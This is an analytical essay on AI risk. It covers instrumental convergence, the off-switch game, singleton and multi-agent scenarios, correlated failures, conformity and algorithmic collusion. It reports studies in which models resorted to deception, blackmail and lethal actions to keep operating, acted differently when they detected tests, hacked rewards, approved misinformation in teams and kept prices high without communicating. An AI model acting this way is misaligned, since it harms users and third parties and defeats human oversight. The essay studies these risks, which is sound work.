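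Gallow's main point is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible would be irrational to acquire resources first, since that would delay the milk. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even the leaning towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

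Thorstad objects that the argument works only if agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently loses its own. It isn't enough that power is useful to them or that they sometimes pursue it. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He also argues that shuffling the rewards tells us little about real agents. Suppose a man values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a man who would rob her, but that doesn't mean the first man nearly became a robber. His values came from his upbringing, just as a machine's come from its training. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

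In another objection, he imagines designers replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so it seems that we could make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would treat Dreamland much like being off, then counting states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

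These objections are convincing against the claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, but they are weaker against the narrower worry about an agent whose task a shutdown would interrupt. An agent that has to buy two boxes of hake tomorrow has a reason to stay on, whatever would be best under other reward functions. How far it will go to stay on depends on what else it values, so gaps in its objective matter here.

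### The off-switch game

Russell proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, tested this idea in a simple model. A robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

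Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to a human who knows the value:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the human decides rationally and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has a reason to keep its off switch working.

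The robot loses this reason to defer if it is certain of its objective. When it is sure that the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts at once or defers to a human who never makes mistakes, so it gains nothing by deferring. With a 10% chance that the human will wrongly press the switch, the robot expects only 9 from deferring and expects to do better by disabling the switch. If the robot is wrong to be certain and the true probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, it will act and lose 2 on average.

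Certainty is the extreme case, but high confidence has a similar effect. In the table, the human is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one. The last column shows how often she can be wrong before the robot stops deferring to her.

| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who is never wrong | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
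|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | any errors at all |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Later work, such as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), restates the model more formally and allows for a human who is not always rational.

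A robot that is less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, so designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were others, the robot might disable its switch, find out the value for itself and then decide. With the numbers above, a robot that can learn the truth on its own has an expected value of 6, compared with 4.6 if it defers to a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

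The more capable the robot is, the weaker its reason to defer. Capability also determines whether the robot can keep itself from being switched off. An agent that can only submit bids at a fish auction may do better if it stays on, but it can't stop its owner from switching it off. An agent that can write software and use other computers might be able to.

### How current models behave

Much of the early evidence for this argument came from simple agents in games. Pierucci and colleagues, who want institutions to supplement training, summarise newer tests on language-model agents. In simulations of insider threats, which test whether a model will betray the organisation it works for, models chose deception, blackmail and even actions that would cause a person's death. They did so when it seemed useful for reaching a goal or staying in operation, sometimes while acknowledging that it was against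 policy. The models, all released in 2025, included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1.

Harmful actions were useful in these simulations, so the results do not show how often models misbehave in ordinary work. They do show that a written policy is not enough to prevent misbehaviour. Other research that Pierucci and colleagues cite suggests that tests can miss problems, because some models can tell whether they are being tested and some appear compliant in tests while pursuing other aims elsewhere. Standard safety training can also fail to remove deceptive behaviour once a model has acquired it.

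Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success. Thorstad mentions an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the agent let go, so it learned to turn the brick on its end. More skilled agents could do more damage this way.

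All of this can happen even if a model doesn't seek power for its own sake. A model may break a rule just because its objective is slightly wrong and puts too much weight on finishing its task.

Pierucci and colleagues also describe a review of the evidence on power-seeking. It found strong evidence that systems exploit flaws in their objectives and growing evidence that their goals misgeneralise, but no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. They think this is probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be true, but we would also expect no examples if the theory were wrong.

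### Do language models maximise anything?

Another objection is that the argument assumes a system that pursues a goal at the expense of everything else, whereas language models learn from human writing and respond to many considerations at once. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would do this. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligent system would take its instructions as literally as Russell's machine does.

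One reply is that a model can describe the right action and then do something else. In the insider-threat simulations, models acknowledged the policies they were violating. So GPT-4o's answer in a conversation with nothing at stake is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has tools and a goal.

Studies also suggest that language models have something like goals. In one study that Pierucci and colleagues describe, researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, and their choices better fitted a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes. In some contexts, the models valued their own well-being above that of humans, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. Seror gave moral dilemmas to about forty models, and at least one model from each major provider behaved as if it were maximising a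 fairly stable moral utility function.

Giving consistent answers to a questionnaire is very different from pursuing a goal by any available means. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is also consistent with stable preferences. His objection therefore remains strong against the claim that language models will seek power regardless of the harm to others. It is much weaker against the claim that they will sometimes deceive people or break rules to finish a task, because they have already done both in tests. Such behavior can harm a market even if none of its agents wants to take over the world, since an agent that is short of credit and intent on buying its hake already has a reason to forge the records.

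## Will advanced AI be one system or many, and can many act as one?

An agent that forges its credit record at a fish auction succeeds only if nobody notices in time to stop it. The auctioneer, the bank and the other buyers all have reasons to check the records, and they may use their own programs to do so. Norms depend on participants like these, so the normative multiagent view applies best when no single participant can overpower the rest. If one system were more capable than everyone else combined, nobody could fine it or shut it out, and the single-optimizer view would fit better. Having many agents doesn't make a market safe if they all make the same mistake or have the same goal, because they won't check one another.

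### One system far ahead

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would each be a singleton.

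The argument that advanced AI will be one dominant system begins with a fast rise in capability. A system that is good at AI research improves itself, and the improved version is better still at making improvements, so it pulls ahead of its competitors. Eventually its lead is large enough to let it dominate everyone else, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage. The system then uses this advantage to stay ahead. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency in this position could stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most for its security. With good enough surveillance, it might stay in power forever.

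If this is true, people have to get one system's goals right before it becomes too powerful to correct. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AI governance*, elsiejang1 writes that this picture shaped nearly all later work on alignment.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. This claim covers every kind of singleton and sets no date. One of his main reasons is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, which is at least as much evidence for a world government as for a dominant machine. He also noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder.

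### A world of services

The engineer Eric Drexler, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, rejected the idea that advanced AI has to be one self-improving mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from the way people already build AI, in which developers produce systems that provide services by performing tasks. A translation system, for example, receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. It may need vast knowledge of the world to translate well, but acquiring money or avoiding shutdown would only interfere with the task.

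Developing AI also consists of tasks, such as finding better algorithms, choosing components, training them and testing the result. Services can take over these tasks one by one. AI could then improve at an accelerating pace through the whole research process, without any program rewriting itself. If this process can supply a new service for any task on demand, people get everything they wanted from a general superintelligent agent without building one.

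It is tempting to reply that a large set of intelligent services amounts to one big agent anyway. Drexler offered several arguments against this:

- **There is no standard way to add up what different agents want.** Rational agents can also reach results that are worse for all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and get 3 each, whereas a single agent controlling both moves would cooperate twice and get 6 for each.
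- **Customers can deal with the services separately.** An owner can ask one system for a buying plan and a competing system for its flaws. If the two were really one agent, she would be asking it to criticise itself.
- **Some services cannot conspire.** A program that always computes the same fixed function cannot negotiate with another program or adapt to its plans.

These arguments show only that services need not merge into one agent. Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a unitary agent and that competitive pressures could produce agent-like behaviour nobody intended. His point about fixed functions also applies to fewer systems now that companies connect agents that exchange messages and delegate work.

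Drexler also expected general-purpose agents to offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. Companies now sell general models that fill in forms and navigate software for users, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* covered in October 2026. However, such models usually improve when their developer releases a new version, which is closer to Drexler's account than to a machine that rewrites itself.

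### A patchwork of specialists

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

For example, a group of AI agents can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for company filings and market news. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, and agent D, which can run code, calculates the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

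They expect many agents mainly because of cost. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for specialists. Recent prices fit this account. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, is already not worth its price for many tasks. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Meta released a model at $0.10 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads) to do repetitive work while a bigger model plans.

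Such a network grows faster when its agents are easier to connect. Shared standards help, such as the Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools and Agent2Agent for connecting agents to each other. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better program for dividing up work. It might happen without a central coordinator, since agents could find and buy one another's skills.

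Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people may not notice a patchwork system emerging, because it can form without the release process in which a developer can test a single model. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose safeguards for the whole network, including market rules and monitoring.

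Cost explains why people would use many agents, but not why general ability would appear in a group first. A single model with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could write the financial report alone. As individual models improve, there may be fewer tasks that only a group can do, and one model could reach general ability before any patchwork of agents does. Businesses might still divide the work afterwards to save money. There would then be many agents and at least one system with general ability on its own, so the world would need both the normative and the single-optimizer view.

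### Who is ahead, and for how long

So far, no developer has kept a long lead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for longer than 98 days.

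These figures make the race look somewhat more open than it was, because they count models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so one company led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The lead has kept changing since then. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a separate index, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. A day later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it ranked first with 59. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS.

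Which system leads also depends on the kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score on Epoch's index, it set a record in mathematics. But Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead at programming, by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues found a similar split in late November, when GPT-6.2 Astra led their benchmark of eleven commercially valuable fields but was weak at software engineering.

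Companies outside the leading group are further behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. A company could also have a lead that public rankings don't show. OpenAI, for instance, gives only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

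This record counts against the idea that one developer is already pulling away. It says less about the future, because the singleton argument concerns what happens once AI does most of the research. A short calculation shows why the speed of progress matters so much. If two developers follow the same path and one is a fixed time behind, then:

gap in capability ≈ speed of progress × time lag

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year on its index since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, a seven-week lead amounts to about 2 points. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would be about 20 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. A lead that is small today could therefore become large without lasting any longer. Nobody knows whether 20 points would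 be enough to stop rivals, since the index doesn't measure that.

AI speeding up its own development would support the singleton argument only if the leader gained more than its followers, or used its larger lead before they caught up. If every leading developer automates research at about the same time, they all move faster and the order may keep changing. Progress has accelerated since 2024, but leads have become shorter than GPT-4's. Epoch AI associates the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning (training by reward), rather than with AI doing the research.

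One recent test suggests that AI cannot yet replace a research staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organisation, and the answer was "not yet." This is only indirect evidence, because models that are poor at graphics and articles could still greatly speed up a laboratory's experiments.

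### When a group counts as one agent

Even if many developers stay close together in capability, their systems might act as a unit. Bostrom would count all sufficiently advanced individuals as one agency if they came to share the same values, and they would then form a singleton without any central command. He also pointed out that a singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

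Human organisations are the usual model for group agency. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group such as a corporation can have beliefs and aims distinct from those of its members. An ordinary voting rule can produce this difference. Suppose three purchasing agents must decide whether to buy a box of hake, and their rule is to buy it only if it is fresh and within budget.

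| | Fresh? | Within budget? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on each question and applies the rule to the answers, it buys the hake, even though two of its three members oppose the purchase. But if the members vote directly on the purchase, the team refuses. Predicting the team's behaviour therefore requires knowing its decision procedure as well as its members' opinions.

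Three criteria help to decide how far a population acts as one agent:

- **Shared objective.** The members want the same outcome, so one will accept a loss if another gains more from it.
- **Shared information.** Each member can find out what the others know and have done. Without this, two agents buying for the same restaurant might each buy two boxes when it needs only two in total.
- **Correlated decisions.** What one member does is good evidence of what the others will do. This can happen without any contact between them, because they have the same design or training.

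### Copies, teams and rivals

A thousand copies of one model could each bid for a different buyer. They would have the same training and perhaps the same instruction, "get hake for your owner", but their goals would conflict because only one of them can win each box. They would also have no access to one another's conversations unless someone connected them. By the first two criteria, they would count as a thousand agents.

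However, their decisions are closely linked. If an unusual message from a seller leads one copy to overpay, it will probably lead the others to overpay too. If training has left the model with an unintended goal, every copy has it. Such a goal might give copies that compete to buy hake for their owners a reason to cooperate, for example if they all want to avoid replacement by a newer model. If they can also communicate, they meet all three criteria, so the single-optimizer view's warnings could apply to the group even if no copy is especially powerful.

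Exact copies may not even need to communicate. If two of them play the prisoner's dilemma and are certain to make the same choice, the only possible results are 6 each and 3 each. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this gives a copy a good reason to cooperate, since its choice does not cause the other's. But if copies do cooperate for this reason, they can coordinate without leaving messages for an auctioneer to find.

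The social network Moltbook shows how easily copies of one AI model can be mistaken for a society. More than a million AI agents registered within days of its launch, and they debated philosophy, drafted a constitution and invented a parody religion. elsiejang1 cautions that the agents were overwhelmingly copies of the same Claude model, running in the same software. Their apparent shared culture may therefore be one model's tendencies repeated many times, and their agreement is weak evidence that they negotiated anything.

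A firm's team of different models can act as one agent. Suppose a restaurant chain uses an expensive model to plan its purchases, a cheap one to search for prices and another company's model to check the invoices. The chain gives them a common objective, and the planning model passes information among them. In the market, the team acts as a single buyer. Since the models come from different developers, they are less likely to make the same error than copies of one model would be. Inside the firm, the invoice checker can still catch the planner's mistakes, provided that it has the authority to stop a payment and does not simply defer to the planner.

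Even the agents of rival firms, which seem the clearest case of independent decision-makers, may run on the same rented model. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI made all of the top five models on Artificial Analysis's index, so firms that want the best will often end up with the same few. Agents that run on the same model may serve different firms and share only public information, such as prices, but they are as likely to fail together as the thousand bidding copies, which also have opposing objectives.

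| | Shared objective | Shared information | Correlated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A thousand copies with different owners** | No, unless training left them a common goal | Only if they can communicate | Strongly |
| **One firm's team of different models** | Yes, set by the firm | Yes, through the planner | Less strongly |
| **Rival firms' agents** | No | Public information only | Strongly if the firms use the same model |

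Correlated errors matter most for norms that rely on several checks. Suppose five auction houses examine the same forged credit record, and each has a 10% chance of missing the forgery. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it responds identically each time, the chance is 1 in 10, and four of the checks add nothing.

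Most real cases lie in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always err together. The share of n agents that err then varies from case to case as much as it would among this many independent agents:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
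| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of having many agents. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of agents can never exceed 10, however many join. Using models from different developers should lower the correlation, though probably not to zero, since developers train on much of the same text. Models from several companies resorted to deception or blackmail in the insider-threat simulations that Pierucci and colleagues describe, so some bad tendencies are not limited to one developer.

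The number of systems in a market can therefore differ from the number of independent decision-makers, and the reason for the difference matters. A fine on the restaurant chain can change how its whole team behaves, because one owner pays and can rewrite the team's instructions. Fining the owners of a thousand copies of a model one by one may do little about a flaw the copies share, because only the model's developer can remove it.

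## Can agents that are each aligned produce a bad outcome together?

Suppose developers have removed every shared flaw, so that each agent does exactly what its owner wants. The market can still turn out badly. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two loyal agents both defect, and each owner gets 3 instead of the 6 she would have got if both had cooperated. Neither owner can fault her own agent, because she would have got 0 if it alone had cooperated.

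The damage can grow with the number of agents. Suppose 100 crews fish the same stock, and each crew has an agent that plans its trips. An extra trip earns the crew 40 euros and costs the fleet 100 euros in future catches, or 1 euro per crew. Each agent plans the extra trip because its own crew comes out 39 euros ahead. When all 100 agents do this, each crew earns 40 euros and loses 100. If there were only two crews, each would bear 50 euros of the cost of its own extra trip, so neither agent would plan one.

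Testing any one of these agents would reveal no problem, since it serves its crew well. Collective misalignment is a bad outcome of this kind, which nobody can predict by testing the members of a group one at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) summed up the problem as "Alignment is Not Enough" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They define alignment as a system acting according to its principal's values and preferences, and argue that capable agents aligned in this sense can still produce disastrous outcomes together, even if their objectives are very similar.

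### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail, depending on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| | Agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example in the fish market |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflict** | Different | The agents miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent cheat each other. |
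| **Miscoordination** | The same | The agents' actions do not fit together. | Two agents of one restaurant chain bid against each other and drive up the price. |
| **Collusion** | Different or the same | The agents cooperate where people want them to compete. | The sellers' agents all keep their prices high. |

Conflict and miscoordination hurt the agents' own principals, who would want to fix the problem. When selling agents collude, however, their principals profit from the higher prices buyers pay. Those principals are best placed to notice the collusion but have little reason to stop it.

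To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned to move left, as in India. Both had the goal of letting the vehicle through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because they come from the agents' incentives.

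The evidence on conflict includes a test in which 15 language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent began to take too much, others often took more too.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

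- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something that others don't. A seller who can't prove that his hake is fresh may not find a buyer at a fair price.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent, or in who talks to whom, spreads through the group.
- **Selection pressures:** training or customers favour harmful traits, for example when owners keep only the most aggressive bidders.
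- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that react to one another create feedback loops. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.
- **Lack of commitment and trust:** agents can't make promises that others believe, or they can make threats that others do believe.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
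- **Weak multi-agent security:** attackers exploit the connections between agents, or split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for several models.

### Harm that no agent intends

Competition can also push a population of agents towards a result that none of them chose. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep walking and he catches up. The group arrives whoever leads. Critch calls a process that continues like this, whoever carries out its steps, a robust agent-agnostic process.

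His main example is a story about what he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, faster than governments can follow. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that consumers are worse off. By the time people realise that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need to survive.

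Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. Each version ends the same way because competition always rewards whoever automates faster. If one company slows down, another takes its place.

A mild version could happen in the fish market. Suppose an owner has her agent ask her before each purchase. This takes a minute, and by then a faster agent has bought the box of fish. She soon lets her agent buy without asking, as her competitors already do. None of them wanted to give up control, but owners whose agents asked first were getting no fish.

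If Critch is right, correcting agents one by one may not be enough. People could give every agent a strong preference against harming humanity, or they could reduce competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways of doing business. He thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary.

The companies in the Production Web thought experiment are not aligned agents. Their real objectives are opaque and come from training that rewarded productivity, so by the end even their boards can't tell whom they serve. A company whose software was truly aligned with its shareholders could automate as fast as any other and spend its gains as the shareholders wished. Competition would not turn such a company against its own shareholders, unless caution slowed it down. But it could still harm everyone else. The agents that plan the extra fishing trips, for example, are perfectly aligned with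 their crews, yet 99% of the cost of each trip falls on other crews.

### Following the majority

Agents can also end up in a bad state when their interests don't conflict. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave 50 copies of a language model two opposing opinions to choose from, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of the other 49 and asked which of the two it supported. The agents had no memory, and nothing in the instructions rewarded agreement. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

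One pair was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved towards gender self-identification when they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started on the side of biological sex classification, some groups still moved towards gender self-identification and others didn't. When 45 started on that side, almost every group stayed there. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, by contrast, groups of the same model always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting split.

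De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group by m, the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then:

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. When nine in ten agents support the second opinion, it picks the first only 8% of the time, so that majority persists even though each agent leans towards the first opinion.

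This equation, which physicists also use for magnets, gives the strongest leaning at which a group can still get stuck on the opinion its members don't favour. The last column below shows how often, according to the formula, an agent with that leaning would pick its favoured opinion in an evenly split group.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Strongest leaning (h) at which a group can get stuck | How often such an agent picks its favoured opinion in an even group |
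|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

Agents that nearly always choose well when their group is evenly split can get stuck on the opinion they would otherwise reject if the pull of the majority is strong enough. By one calculation, this could happen on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of the agents holding the disfavoured opinion matched these predictions well.

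The groups in these experiments got stuck only under outside pressure, but the effect could last after the pressure ended. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, and the group stayed on that side after they removed those agents. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed position had no lasting effect. For the most vulnerable pairs, adding fewer than 10% was enough to cause a lasting shift.

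In this study, "misaligned" describes a group that settles on the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even start, whatever people think of either opinion. The opinion pairs include cats and dogs as well as contested political questions. The agents saw no arguments and had no task, and De Marzo and colleagues used small models or set reasoning to a minimum. Rewording the instructions also moved some pairs in or out of the danger zone.

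Newer models conform too. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, using a method based on psychologist Solomon Asch's studies of how people go along with a wrong majority. The models had to choose between two words. When a model sometimes chose each word on its own, one other participant shifted its answers by 22 percentage points on average, and ten shifted them by 49. When one word was far-fetched, no model shifted by more than 2 points. So a majority is unlikely to persuade these models of something absurd, but it has a lot of influence on open questions, which include many questions about values.

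### Teams that lose a shared concern

Agents on a company's team all work for the same principal, and if they run on the same model, they have all had the same safety training. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether that training remains effective when agents work as a team. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team built from the same model.

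Ten of the tasks were consulting projects based on cases brought by US federal agencies. One was to plan how a regional bank could increase its market share and profits, which Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. The consulting teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The other two were software tasks. One was to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false articles get more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge.

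Shen and colleagues scored each result for business value and for ethics. In the consulting tasks, a language model scored ethics using Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on the share of false articles or missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business value and worse on ethics. In consulting, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a 1-to-7 scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 against 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale.

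The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to make financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. When other agents raised ethical concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve its plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible. The colleague approved it, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

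The result depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The newer model almost closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings. In the third, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that profit and ethics conflict, which makes the gap easier to find than it would be in routine work.

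### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers also face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers benefit when they fail to cooperate. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market in which four sellers each pay 1 to make a unit of a product. If they compete, each charges 1.33 and makes a profit of 0.08. If they act like a monopoly, each charges 2.05 and makes 0.20, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 2% to 24%. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it makes 0.34 and each of the others makes 0.08.

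Language models often keep prices high in such markets without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices repeatedly. The agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate or punish a rival for low prices. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were still above that level when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. When the instructions instead repeated the focus on long-term profit, prices were higher and profits came close to those of a monopoly.

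To look for the cause, Fish and colleagues also rewound a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Their main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the ones they started with.

Lee wanted to know what happens when the sellers use different models. He took the cheapest model from each of four companies, set reasoning to a minimum and ran every market for 200 rounds, 20 times over. When all four sellers ran on the same model, they captured these shares of the extra profit that a monopoly would make:

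| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT sellers did not compete either. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where they lost too many customers to profit.

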